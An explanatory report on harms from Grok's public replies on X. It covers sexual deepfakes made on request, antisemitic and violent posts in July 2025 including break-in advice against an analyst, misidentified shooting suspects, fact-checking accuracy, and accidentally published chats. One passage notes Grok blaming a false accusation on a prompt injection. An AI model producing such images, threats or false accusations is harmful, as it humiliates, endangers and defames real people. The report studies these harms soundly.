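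In Umbach's survey, 18% of adults had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, more than five times the share who had made, shared or threatened to share them. Curiosity was the main reason. Men were more likely than women to have viewed them (29% against 8%) and to report amusement or arousal, while women more often felt empathy for the person depicted and disgust at the creator. *Just Checking It Out?* (Clancy, Maas and colleagues, 2021) discusses "slutpages", where groups of mostly male friends post and rate images of women. It cites an earlier study in which 40% of men and 30% of women had viewed such pages. People have to visit a slutpage to see its images, but readers of a thread on X come across a picture while looking for something else, so the audience includes people who would never have sought it out.

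### How much worse publicity makes it

The best experimental evidence on what an audience adds for targets comes from Swiss schools. In *Is Cyberbullying Worse than Traditional Bullying?*, Sticca and Perren (2012) gave 838 pupils, aged nearly 14 on average, short descriptions of one pupil mistreating another. In one set, a pupil learned of being left out of a popular birthday party, and in another, a pupil was humiliated. Each set had four versions, covering every combination of private or public and online or offline. The private versions used channels such as a letter or an email. The public versions used the classroom blackboard or Facebook, and stated that all the classmates could see it. The pupils ranked the four versions from most to least severe.

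They overwhelmingly ranked the public versions as more severe. Public humiliations averaged 3.31 and private ones 1.69, on a ranking from 1 (least severe) to 4 (most severe). The effect size for publicity was between 0.83 and 0.91, where 0.5 already counts as large. Whether the humiliation happened online made no significant difference to the rankings of the private versions and only a small difference to those of the public versions, with an effect size of at most 0.20.

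The pupils ranked the scenarios, so the averages show which version they thought was worse, but not by how much. If every pupil had ranked both public humiliations above both private ones, the averages would have been 3.5 and 1.5, even if they all thought the difference was slight. The observed gap of 1.62 is about four-fifths of that maximum gap of 2, so the teenagers largely agreed about the order, but they could have thought public humiliation was twice as bad or only a little worse. They were also judging imaginary events that happened to someone else. The researchers argue that many of them would have known such events at first hand, but the experiment measured perceived severity, not depression or anxiety in actual targets.

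In a second experiment, with 881 pupils, Sticca and Perren varied whether the victim knew who the bully was. Pupils ranked anonymous bullying as worse, with moderate effect sizes of 0.30 to 0.47. When strangers target a woman through Grok, the abuse is often both public and anonymous. No pupil judged that combination, because the researchers tested publicity and anonymity in separate experiments to keep the descriptions simple.

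The weak effect of the online setting fits with *Testing assumptions about cyberbullying* (2013), which concluded that online bullying may not be uniformly more harmful than other kinds. It also concluded that help for victims could depend on the context and severity of the bullying rather than the method. In an earlier survey of 533 pupils, which Sticca and Perren describe, pupils rated bullying by picture or video clip as worse than traditional bullying, and bullying by text message as less severe. Pictures are vivid and also spread easily, so the survey can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of its audience, but it gives some reason to expect a public image from Grok to hurt more than a public insult in words.

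Whether the Swiss result applies to @grok depends on who sees the replies. The imaginary audience in the study was a whole class that the victim would face the next morning. Most Grok replies get few views, many of them from strangers. Twenty strangers may matter less to a target than five colleagues, although she usually cannot tell who has looked. Sticca and Perren did not vary the audience's size or its relationship to the victim, so their work cannot show which matters more.

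Their explanation for the result does carry over. They suggest that public bullying is worse partly because the victim loses control. If someone insults you privately, nobody else can pass it on, but once a whole class has seen it, you can do little to stop it spreading. A picture on a blackboard is easier to take down than one on Facebook, and a target on X can't delete a picture that Grok's account posted. Reporting it may not help much. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X, from before @grok began replying in public, in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, whereas copyright complaints about such content got it removed quickly.

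Interviews with targets give a fuller picture of the harm but don't isolate its causes. McGlynn and colleagues (2021) interviewed 75 people who had experienced image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, creating or sharing sexual images without consent. As Fontana and colleagues summarise, the harm went beyond immediate distress to social rupture, isolation and a sense of existential threat. Social rupture, a break in a person's relationships and place in the world, is plainly connected to what other people have seen or might see. In the Australian interviews, targets often learned of the images from someone else. Taylor was at work when people began messaging about an account in her name, which used her face on another woman's naked body.

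These studies don't show how much less the same people would have suffered if nobody else had seen the images. Most of the 75 interviews also predate easy AI image tools, so they mainly concern real photographs and recordings. A fake reveals nothing true about the target's body, and readers of a Grok thread can see from the request that the image is fake, which may keep them from believing she posed for it. They can still laugh at it or be aroused by it, and the visible request no longer protects her once somebody copies the picture out of the thread.

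### Injury without an audience

A picture can do harm even while it stays private. Of the 15 targets Flynn and colleagues interviewed, nine reported that someone had created an image of them and eight that someone had shared one. Eight reported a threat to create an image, and seven a threat to share one. A friend of one target, Zara, threatened to make naked pictures of her and tell people she had sent them to him. He could frighten her without having anything to publish. Another target, Ashanti, described being "held hostage" with the photos.

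Threats like these depend on an audience that has not yet seen the picture. A private tool suits a blackmailer as well as a public one, perhaps better, because he loses his leverage once everyone has seen the picture. Making outputs private by default would therefore do nothing for people like Zara. It would also leave some targets unsure whether a picture exists, how explicit it is and who has it. A public reply at least shows the woman what was made and which account asked for it, although others see it too.

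Many people also object to the mere creation of such pictures. Brigham and colleagues (2024) surveyed 315 people in the United States about AI-made images of others created without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed both creating and sharing such images, especially those showing sexual acts, Fontana and colleagues report. According to Flynn and colleagues, respondents were more tolerant of searching for or viewing sexual deepfakes, and those who found creating deepfakes acceptable most often said that it did no harm. Brigham and colleagues suspected that anonymity and distance from the target kept viewers from appreciating the harm. That could also apply to readers of a thread, who did not ask for the picture and may not feel responsible for looking.

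*'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) surveyed 7,231 people in the same three countries as Umbach's survey, using short scenarios. Respondents' judgements varied with who the target was, her relationship to the creator and how he used the content, though the title reflects the view that a fake is abuse regardless. Such surveys measure public disapproval, which is useful for deciding what to prohibit, but they don't measure injury. A woman who never learns of a picture can't be distressed by it, however wrong it was to make it.

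The evidence supports the view that publicity makes an existing wrong worse. If a company moved all of Grok's sexual pictures into private chats, the public would no longer see them and targets would no longer get notifications about them, but the company would still be producing the pictures.

### When the audience joins in

On X, people in the audience can make their own requests as well as watch, and research on online crowds offers some idea of why they make them.

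For *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* (2021), Alice Marwick interviewed 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine trust and safety workers at social platforms. In the pattern Marwick describes, someone accuses a person of breaking a group's moral rules, and an account with many followers spreads the accusation. Members of the group then send the target abusive messages, feeling justified because they believe the target has done wrong. No one has to organise the attack, and a participant who sends one message may not consider it harassment, even though the target receives hundreds.

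Marwick's account partly fits what happened to Grok's targets. Each requester could think of his own post as trivial, and Musk, who has an enormous following, drew attention to the trend by posting his own bikini picture. But the account depends on someone accusing the target of something, and most of the women reporters wrote about had only posted a photograph. It fits better when users responded to a woman's objection with more explicit requests, or when they targeted Muslim women for their headscarves. In the other cases, group amusement seems a more likely explanation than moral anger.

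A closer parallel may be the "scavenger hunts" that Nygård and colleagues describe, in which members of online forums work together to find nude pictures of named women. The members praise one another for bravery and use military language, and the hunt gives them a sense of solidarity. In Grok's threads, several people also work on one target and can see each other's results. But the participants may be strangers who never meet again, and the AI does all the work, which leaves less skill or daring to admire.

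Rewards from other users can also teach people to repeat a behaviour. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, people on a simulated network learned to choose outraged posts when these brought more approval. The experiments matter because an outside event could have increased both the outrage and the approval in the Twitter data.

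The reward for making abusive requests may come from Grok rather than from likes. The study measured outrage, so it does not show that likes train people to make such requests, and other users rarely repost Grok's replies. A user who posts an insult has to hope that somebody reacts, whereas one who asks Grok for a picture often gets it within moments. Private chat gives the requester the same reward, but in a public thread everyone reading also learns that the request worked. Repeat requesters account for over half of the confirmed cases in the spring data, which would fit with learning from rewards, but also with a small group of people who were determined from the start.

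A public audience can help the target as well. Sticca and Perren point out that every witness to bullying is a potential defender, and that bystanders' reactions may make the experience more or less embarrassing for the victim. In the observational studies they cite, bystanders supported the victim in only 19% of aggressive acts. Those studies were of children in person. Adults on X may be braver at a distance, or may scroll past, assuming someone else will step in. Nobody has measured how often readers defended the women in Grok's threads, or whether it helped.

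### The missing test

This setting is almost unstudied. Fontana and colleagues note that earlier research on sexual deepfakes assumed the older sequence of separate steps, and they know of no earlier academic study of a system like @grok. Their data include no interviews with requesters or targets. The available evidence therefore includes people's explanations of why they used other tools and records of what people did with @grok, but no study connects the two.

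Nobody has published a test of whether removing the audience reduces abusive requests. X's restrictions in January changed who could ask for a picture and what Grok would draw, but Grok's replies remained public, so the drop that followed doesn't show what removing the audience would do. To test this, X could tell some randomly chosen users that any picture would come to them privately, leave the others with public replies, and count the abusive requests from each group. X could refuse to generate the abusive pictures in both groups, since the test needs only the requests. That would protect the targets from the images, but the first group's requests would also have to be private, and repeated refusals would soon discourage users in both groups.

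The researchers would also have to track users' requests in the private chat and the Grok app. If requesters mainly want an audience, those who lose access to public replies should make fewer abusive requests in total. If most are curious or want the pictures for sexual reasons, they would ask elsewhere and the total would hardly change, though far fewer women would find the results under their own photographs.

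## False statements in public threads and their correction

A false statement does most of its damage when people believe it, whereas a fake sexual picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. In a private chat, the user knows what they asked, can scroll back through the conversation and may see a notice that the model makes mistakes. Someone reading a thread on X did not write the request and may never have seen such a notice. The notice may have legal weight, but it doesn't appear in a screenshot of the thread.

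The missing earlier turns can matter a lot. Mei and colleagues describe a user who asked Grok to explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. A screenshot of only the second answer would hide how the user had led up to it. Users also quote old Grok posts to support an argument instead of asking again, so an answer can turn up in a conversation about something else.

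Grok's answers in public threads often don't include a source that readers could check. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether something was true. Only 30.4% of the answers they analysed named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Readers may trust these answers anyway. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to consider AI less biased or more reliable than a stranger online. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, argues that X's design can give the impression that Grok is a reliable way to verify a post, even if X never promises this.

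### The posts of July 2025

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind the @grok account. Over the next day, the account praised Hitler and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. In one post, Grok put a name to a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and implied that her surname fit a pattern. When several users asked what that meant, Grok stated the slur explicitly in further public replies, CBS News reported.

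The same day, users used the account to target Will Stancil, a Minnesota policy analyst who often argued with far-right accounts on X. At their request, Grok posted graphic descriptions of people raping and murdering him, along with advice on breaking into his home. Stancil counted hundreds of these posts, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). He was less disturbed by Grok than by the people making the requests, whom he described as a mob that kept wanting to go further. Five months later, users did much the same with pictures of women.

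The same advice from a private chatbot could help an intruder just as much. But because these replies were public, Stancil could raise the alarm early and take screenshots before the company began deleting the worst posts.

The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company deleted several of the antisemitic posts on 8 July, and IBTimes UK found that one of that day's posts about Stancil had apparently gone by the next day. Most of the deleted posts were therefore probably up for between a few hours and a day or two. Their reach is harder to establish because the news reports gave no view counts. Stancil had nearly 102,000 followers, according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*, but it is unclear how many of them opened the threads.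 Screenshots outlasted the posts, and PolitiFact relied on them when it listed Grok's most notable falsehoods and offensive posts of 2025.

The public setting seems to have helped cause the posts as well as spread them. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to answer extremist posts with more extremism (explanation quoted by the programmer Willison, 2025). In a private chat, Grok has no other people's posts to imitate unless the user supplies them. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze the public account but left the private chat running, which fits the company's statement that the fault was in the code for @grok.

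### Wrong names in breaking news

In September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in Utah. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect before the authorities released a name. Grok eventually posted that it had made a mistake, but by then other users were circulating the wrong person's name and face.

One of the people falsely accused online was a 77-year-old Canadian. An account posing as a Reno television station had posted his name and photograph, and Grok repeated the claim in replies to users, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism. Grok did not start the rumour, but it could have confirmed it to a user who doubted it and asked. The replies later disappeared, and neither report says how many people had seen them or exactly how long they were up.

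Grok also made "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs of the suspect. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then warned that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. In another case, according to the AI Incident Database, a face Grok invented spread widely alongside a false name, and at least two uninvolved men were reportedly harassed.

A wrong answer can also deny someone credit. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, in which 15 people died, Grok repeatedly misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, who had wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reported that one reply described the genuine video of him as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and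 called for an assassination, then attributed this to a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions).

### How good a fact-checker Grok is

Reporters pick out the worst answers, so these cases don't show how often Grok is wrong. The largest study, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests made on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to a similar bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. A revised version from September 2026 counts 1.56 million requests. Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of the Grok interactions they studied as fact-checking, but they let one interaction count under several categories.

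Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's bot agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0%. The revised version used 188 posts and three hired professionals. According to Wack and Warren's summary, Grok 3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3%.

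In the later figures, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the fact-checkers disagreed with each other about two times in five, and rates of agreement don't show how often anyone was right. In the earlier version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often when the researchers queried it through xAI's developer interface than when it replied on X, so part of the public bot's weakness may come from how the company set it up.

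Another way to check the bots is to compare their ratings with Community Notes, X's own correction system. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and X displays a note if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. According to Fontana and colleagues, Renault's study found significant agreement between the notes and both bots. But in an early version of the study, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had marked as misleading.

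Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both had assessed, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, readers can always see that a fact-check is Grok's because the @grok account posts it.

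### Asking Grok to do the correcting

Some people tag Grok because they don't want to correct a stranger themselves. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 50 corrections written by people with 50 made through Grok, across five contentious topics. Within 24 hours, 72% of the human corrections drew at least one personal attack, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

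The gap is too large to be chance, but the study was observational, so Grok may not have caused it. People who write their own corrections may be ruder, or may already be in a quarrel. Few people see Grok's replies, so there are fewer people to attack anyone. Some of the anger may also be aimed at the bot instead, since Mei and colleagues found users deriding Grok as a servant of Musk or of the mainstream media. A polite thread also doesn't mean anyone changed their mind.

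Grok is also not always neutral. Mei and colleagues classified it as an advocate for one user's side in 19.4% of interactions and as an arbiter of a disputed fact in 11.2%. *@GrokSet (2026)*, another collection of conversations with Grok, also shows users asking it to settle polarised political arguments. Someone who tags Grok in an argument often wants support, and a reader who arrives later may take the answer for an independent judgment.

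### Who notices a mistake

In April 2023 the law professor Jonathan Turley wrote that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of sexually harassing students and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) recounts that Turley knew only because another law professor, who was researching harassment cases, had received the answer and told him. If that professor had believed the answer and said nothing, Turley would have had no chance to object.

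Outsiders can test a private chatbot by asking it questions. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting the claims it was checking to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and found multiple errors, including wrong locations for war footage. Such tests don't show what answers other users received. Public replies allowed CBS News to find ten wrong accusations, and Wack and Warren to study tens of thousands of real exchanges.

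Anyone in a public thread who knows that a statement is false can also object to it. Mei and colleagues found that users criticised Grok's behaviour in 7.9% of interactions and debated with it in 13.5%. Grok sometimes apologised and changed its answer, but often kept it. Objectors aren't always right, and some were angry because Grok had contradicted a conspiracy theory. Most mistakes probably pass without comment, since 56.9% of Grok's replies received no reply.

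A Community Note can correct a post more prominently than a reply by Grok, but it works quite differently. In this comparison, the view count comes from Mei and colleagues, and the other figures come from Wack and Warren.

| | Grok's reply | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Any user's request | A volunteer decides to write one |
| Check before it appears | No human check | Ratings from other contributors |
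| Typical timing | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok about the post |
| Coverage of the posts users asked about | Answers recovered for 83% of requests | Displayed on 3.3% of posts |
| Where it appears | Below the request, in the thread | On the disputed post itself |
| Typical audience | 20 views after 48 hours | Anyone who sees the post while the note is up |
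| Possible verdicts | True, false or mixed | Misleading only |

The notes are poorly suited to correcting Grok itself. Of the 5,384 replies in Wack and Warren's data, only one had a displayed note. Grok's answers are also replies, so very few of them probably have notes, although nobody has counted. X also doesn't display notes saying that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok about, and none appeared. If Grok calls a genuine video fake, as it did after Bondi Beach, volunteers can't display a confirmation under the video and could only try to get a note displayed on Grok's reply.

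Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how participation in the programme would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok launched on X, contributors, requests, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. The programme has been declining slowly anyway, and a projection can't rule out other causes. But if people treat a quick answer from Grok as a substitute for a note, X loses some of the volunteers who might have caught Grok's mistakes.

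### Whether the correction reaches the same people

When Grok correctly rebuts a false claim, few of the people who saw the claim see the correction, because Grok's replies get far fewer views than the posts they are about. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found a median of 44 views per reply, slightly more than Mei and colleagues found. Requests to verify a post also came late, typically six hours after it appeared. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-made video of a destroyed airport that passed 6.8 million views. Even a correct reply would make little difference to what those viewers believed if only a few dozen people saw it.

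The notes reach more readers of the original post, but they appear late. Among posts that eventually got a helpful note, Bobek and colleagues found that the note typically appeared 21 hours after the post, and that in 85.7% of cases someone had already asked Grok by then. More requests to Grok did not make a helpful note significantly more likely, so the volunteers don't seem to treat them as a sign that a post needs one. Anyone who read a wrong answer from Grok before the note appeared could easily have missed the note.

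Small audiences also limit the damage when Grok is wrong, unless people copy the answer elsewhere. After Kirk's death, Grok gave a wrong name and later admitted the mistake, but the admission could not reach all the other posts that repeated the name. Deleting a false reply stops new readers from finding it in the thread but doesn't tell earlier readers that it was false.

None of these studies tracked whether the people who saw an error later saw its correction. Wack and Warren did not observe whether even the users who asked Grok questions believed its answers, and participants in Renault's experiment saw fact-checks because the researchers presented them. A private chat service has an advantage because it knows which user received a wrong answer and could send that user a correction, but someone would first have to notice the error.

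## Users who published private conversations by mistake

A public output can also harm the person who asked for it. In 2025, strangers could read conversations with Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok that users had apparently meant to keep to themselves or send to a friend. None of these services published private chats by default. The users had pressed a share button, as Meta and OpenAI pointed out when reporters found the conversations.

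### From a share button to a stranger's screen

A chat with an AI model looks private because the user is talking only to a program. People are also used to share buttons on their phones, which usually open a menu for choosing a friend or another app. In Meta's app, the share button led instead to a "Post" button that sent the conversation to a public feed. Some users seemed to think that "Share" saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025).

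In ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the button creates an unlisted link to a copy of the conversation. Search engines find pages using crawlers, which are programs that follow links. If a requester sends the link to a friend and the friend pastes it into a public forum, a crawler can find it there. The search engine can then show the conversation to anyone who searches for matching words, and the requester may never learn that the friend posted it.

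Companies can keep such pages out of search results, but the controls are easy to get wrong. A "noindex" tag tells search engines not to list a page, while a robots.txt file tells crawlers not to open it. If a site uses both, a crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page and so never reads the tag, and the search engine may still list the address if it appears elsewhere. Search Engine Journal found conflicting rules for Claude's shared pages in July 2026.

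### Three exposures in 2025

Meta AI's Discover feed opened in late April 2025. Most of what people posted there was harmless, such as silly images and requests for recipes, but Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg has created the saddest place on the internet* (2025) also found conversations about health, bereavement, money and legal disputes. Some of these conversations included phone numbers or email addresses. The feed also carried voice recordings, at least two of which seemed to come from people who did not know the microphone was on.

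Users' real Instagram or Facebook handles appeared beside their posts. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that the reporter easily traced almost all of the personal conversations to real people.

In mid-June Meta added a warning to the button that posts to the feed. Meta told users that posted prompts were "public and visible to everyone" and advised against sharing sensitive information. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* noted that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. The feed began to show fewer text conversations. *Meta AI funnels AI videos from creators into new 'Vibes' feed* reported that in September Meta replaced Discover with Vibes, which doesn't show prompts.

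ChatGPT gave its users a more explicit choice. After pressing "Share", they could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A note in smaller, lighter text explained that the chat could then appear in web searches, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025). On 30 July 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported that a simple Google search brought up nearly 4,500 of these conversations. They included accounts of addiction, abuse and mental illness. ChatGPT did not display the users' names, but some people had given enough detail to identify themselves.

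OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear". Within days it removed the option and began having the pages removed from search results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the feature "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is*). Google told Ars Technica that OpenAI was fully responsible for the indexing.

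Grok's users had less information about what sharing did. Forbes (2025) reported on 20 August that pressing "share" created a link and also made the page available to search engines, without any warning. Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that these included medical and psychological questions.

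### Counting pages and counting people

The large figures in these reports count conversations, and nobody has converted them into a number of people.

| Where the conversations were | What the figure counts | Conversations | What is known about the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Discover feed | The reports gave no total | Unknown | Handles were visible; Business Insider contacted more than 20 people and one replied |
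| ChatGPT pages on Google | Results of Fast Company's search | Nearly 4,500 | No names displayed; many chats had no identifying details |
| ChatGPT pages on Google | Pages one researcher copied | Nearly 100,000 | No count |
| Grok pages on Google | Google's own estimate | More than 370,000 | No count |

*Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025), published six days after Fast Company's report, gives the higher ChatGPT figure. That figure is more than 20 times the earlier one, which Fast Company had warned was probably incomplete.

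One person can share dozens of conversations, so there were probably fewer people than pages. Some of them also knew they were publishing. The ChatGPT collection, for example, contained many requests for help with LinkedIn posts, which few people would mind a stranger reading. The one person who answered Business Insider said he had not meant to publish his chat, but one reply isn't enough to estimate what share of the feed was accidental. Other posts also appeared accidental. One user added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, and strangers sometimes replied to warn people that everyone could see what they had written.

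### Repeats and copies

A year later the same thing happened to users of Claude. In late July 2026, members of a Reddit forum found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared conversations on Google. Some reportedly contained names, home addresses or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). The search soon stopped working, but many of the pages still opened for anyone who had the link.

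Taking down a shared page doesn't remove any copies of it. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* described conversations that anyone could read on the Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages. Researchers have used the same archive to find shared links for *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with five chatbots. They remove identifying information and check the results with an AI model, but they are still adding conversations. A chat that a user shared with a friend in 2025 could therefore have been added to a research dataset without the user knowing.

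Some conversations may be exposed even if the user never presses "Share". For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what each website sent to other companies. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier to at least one outside company, usually through advertising or analytics code. Three sent readable text from the conversation to a Microsoft service that records how people use a website.

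LeakyLM, a 2026 study from the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, found that Grok and Perplexity sent trackers the addresses of conversations, and that anyone with an address could often open the page. In a blog post also titled *LeakyLM*, ndurner objected that the institute had overstated its case, since it had no evidence that the tracking companies had read any conversations. The objection is fair, because an advertising company that could open a page may not have done so. The exposure is also far narrower than a listing on Google.

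*Skaggs v. X.AI*, a proposed class action filed in California in May 2026, challenges this tracking. It alleges that Grok's website secretly passed whole conversations to Google, Meta and TikTok (*Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*, 2026). The claim does not depend on whether a share button was misleading, so a win for the plaintiffs would not settle whether users who pressed one had agreed to publish their conversations.

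Ten US senators briefly referred to the Discover feed in an August 2025 letter to Meta about chatbots and children, released by Senator Schatz's office (2025). They warned that children probably don't understand the implications of what they share with a chatbot, and cited an article about the feed in a footnote. None of their eleven questions was about the feed.

### Defaults and misjudged audiences

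People tend to leave default settings unchanged. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse. The wording also differed ("Notify me" or "Do NOT notify me"), and the researchers found that both the default and the wording made a difference.

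The default effect predicts that a pre-ticked box for publication would expose many inattentive users. It doesn't explain what happened on ChatGPT, where the search option was off by default and inattentive users should have left it off. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* suggested that some people had got used to ticking boxes without reading the text. Others may have thought "discoverable" meant their friend could find the chat. The default effect applies better to Grok, because creating a link also opened the page to search engines and users had no box to untick.

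Users who do choose a visibility setting can still misjudge their audience. Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, asked 200 Facebook users who they wanted to see particular items and compared the answers with the actual settings. The two matched only 37% of the time. When they differed, the setting almost always showed the item to more people than the user wanted. Facebook's settings in 2011 were complicated, so the percentage can't be applied to chatbots. But Facebook users knew they had an audience, whereas someone talking to a chatbot may not be thinking about one. The security expert Rachel Tobac, quoted by Engadget, made this point about the Discover feed, saying that people "do not expect their AI chat bot prompts to show up" in a social feed.

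A company could measure how often users misunderstand the "Share" button by asking a sample of them, just after they press it, who they think can now read the conversation. If many answer "only my friend" when search engines can index the page, the button is misleading, even if sharing takes several steps.

### What agreeing to publish would require

A requester can agree to publication only if they understand what will happen to this particular conversation. When they share it, they need to know that strangers will be able to read it and that deleting it later may not remove every copy. They also need to know whether their name will appear on it and whether search engines can list it. And they should be able to send a chat to one person without publishing it, since otherwise they have to make it public just to show it to that person.

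The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, asked Meta to mark clearly when a prompt was about to become public, explain sharing in plainer words, and use the sharing menu that phone users already know. It also asked Meta to notify people who had already posted and tell them how to delete what they hadn't meant to share. Mozilla said that Meta had introduced a mandatory warning screen, but only briefly. The notification would have helped most with existing posts, because people who don't know they have published something have no reason to try to delete it.

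The companies replied that users had chosen to share, and users did press the buttons that published their conversations. Meta described posting as a multi-step process with some deliberate friction. But two taps show only that the user wanted to do something with the conversation, not that they knew what "Post" would do. When Gizmodo asked Meta why so many people seemed to have posted by mistake, the spokesperson did not respond. A warning shown only on the first share is also weak evidence of consent to later ones, since someone who first posts a cartoon dog might later post a medical question.

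OpenAI had the best case that its users had consented. They had to choose a chat, press "Share" and tick a separate box next to a note that mentioned web searches. Anyone who did this after reading the note had agreed to what happened. But the note was easy to miss, and OpenAI later concluded that the option led to too many accidents, which weakens its earlier defence.

The same reply would not work for Grok as Forbes described it. Its users chose to make a link, but nobody told them that search engines could also access it, so making a link to share a conversation with a friend did not mean agreeing to let everyone read it.

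Claude falls between the two. It told users that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, but did not clearly warn them about search engines, according to TechSpot (2026). Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the links were not discoverable "unless people choose to share them themselves", and that search engines could find only those that had appeared somewhere public. However, a recipient may post the link publicly, and the requester's consent to send them the chat doesn't cover that. A page that only a named recipient could open would prevent this, because the link wouldn't work for anyone else.

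## Publication in defamation law: one reader or many

If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can sue for defamation in the United States even if only one stranger read the accusation. But the plaintiff must also prove several other things, most of which are easier to prove when the accusation appears in a public thread.

Defamation is mainly state law, so the details vary by state. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's guide for clients, lists four elements. The plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated something to a third party, that it was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, that the defendant was at fault, and that it harmed the plaintiff's reputation. Delaware's courts list five, including that the third party understood that the statement was defamatory.

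The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to show negligence, which means a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite. When the defendant is a company, courts look at what the people responsible for the statement knew. All this assumes that the company counts as the speaker and that Section 230 doesn't protect it, which are separate disputes.

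### The one-reader rule

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that judges often follow. Section 577 defines publication as communicating defamatory matter "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed". The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives everyday examples: a personal letter, a telephone call, or a note about a former employee's job record. If someone calls you a thief with nobody else present, you have no claim, because your reputation has not changed.

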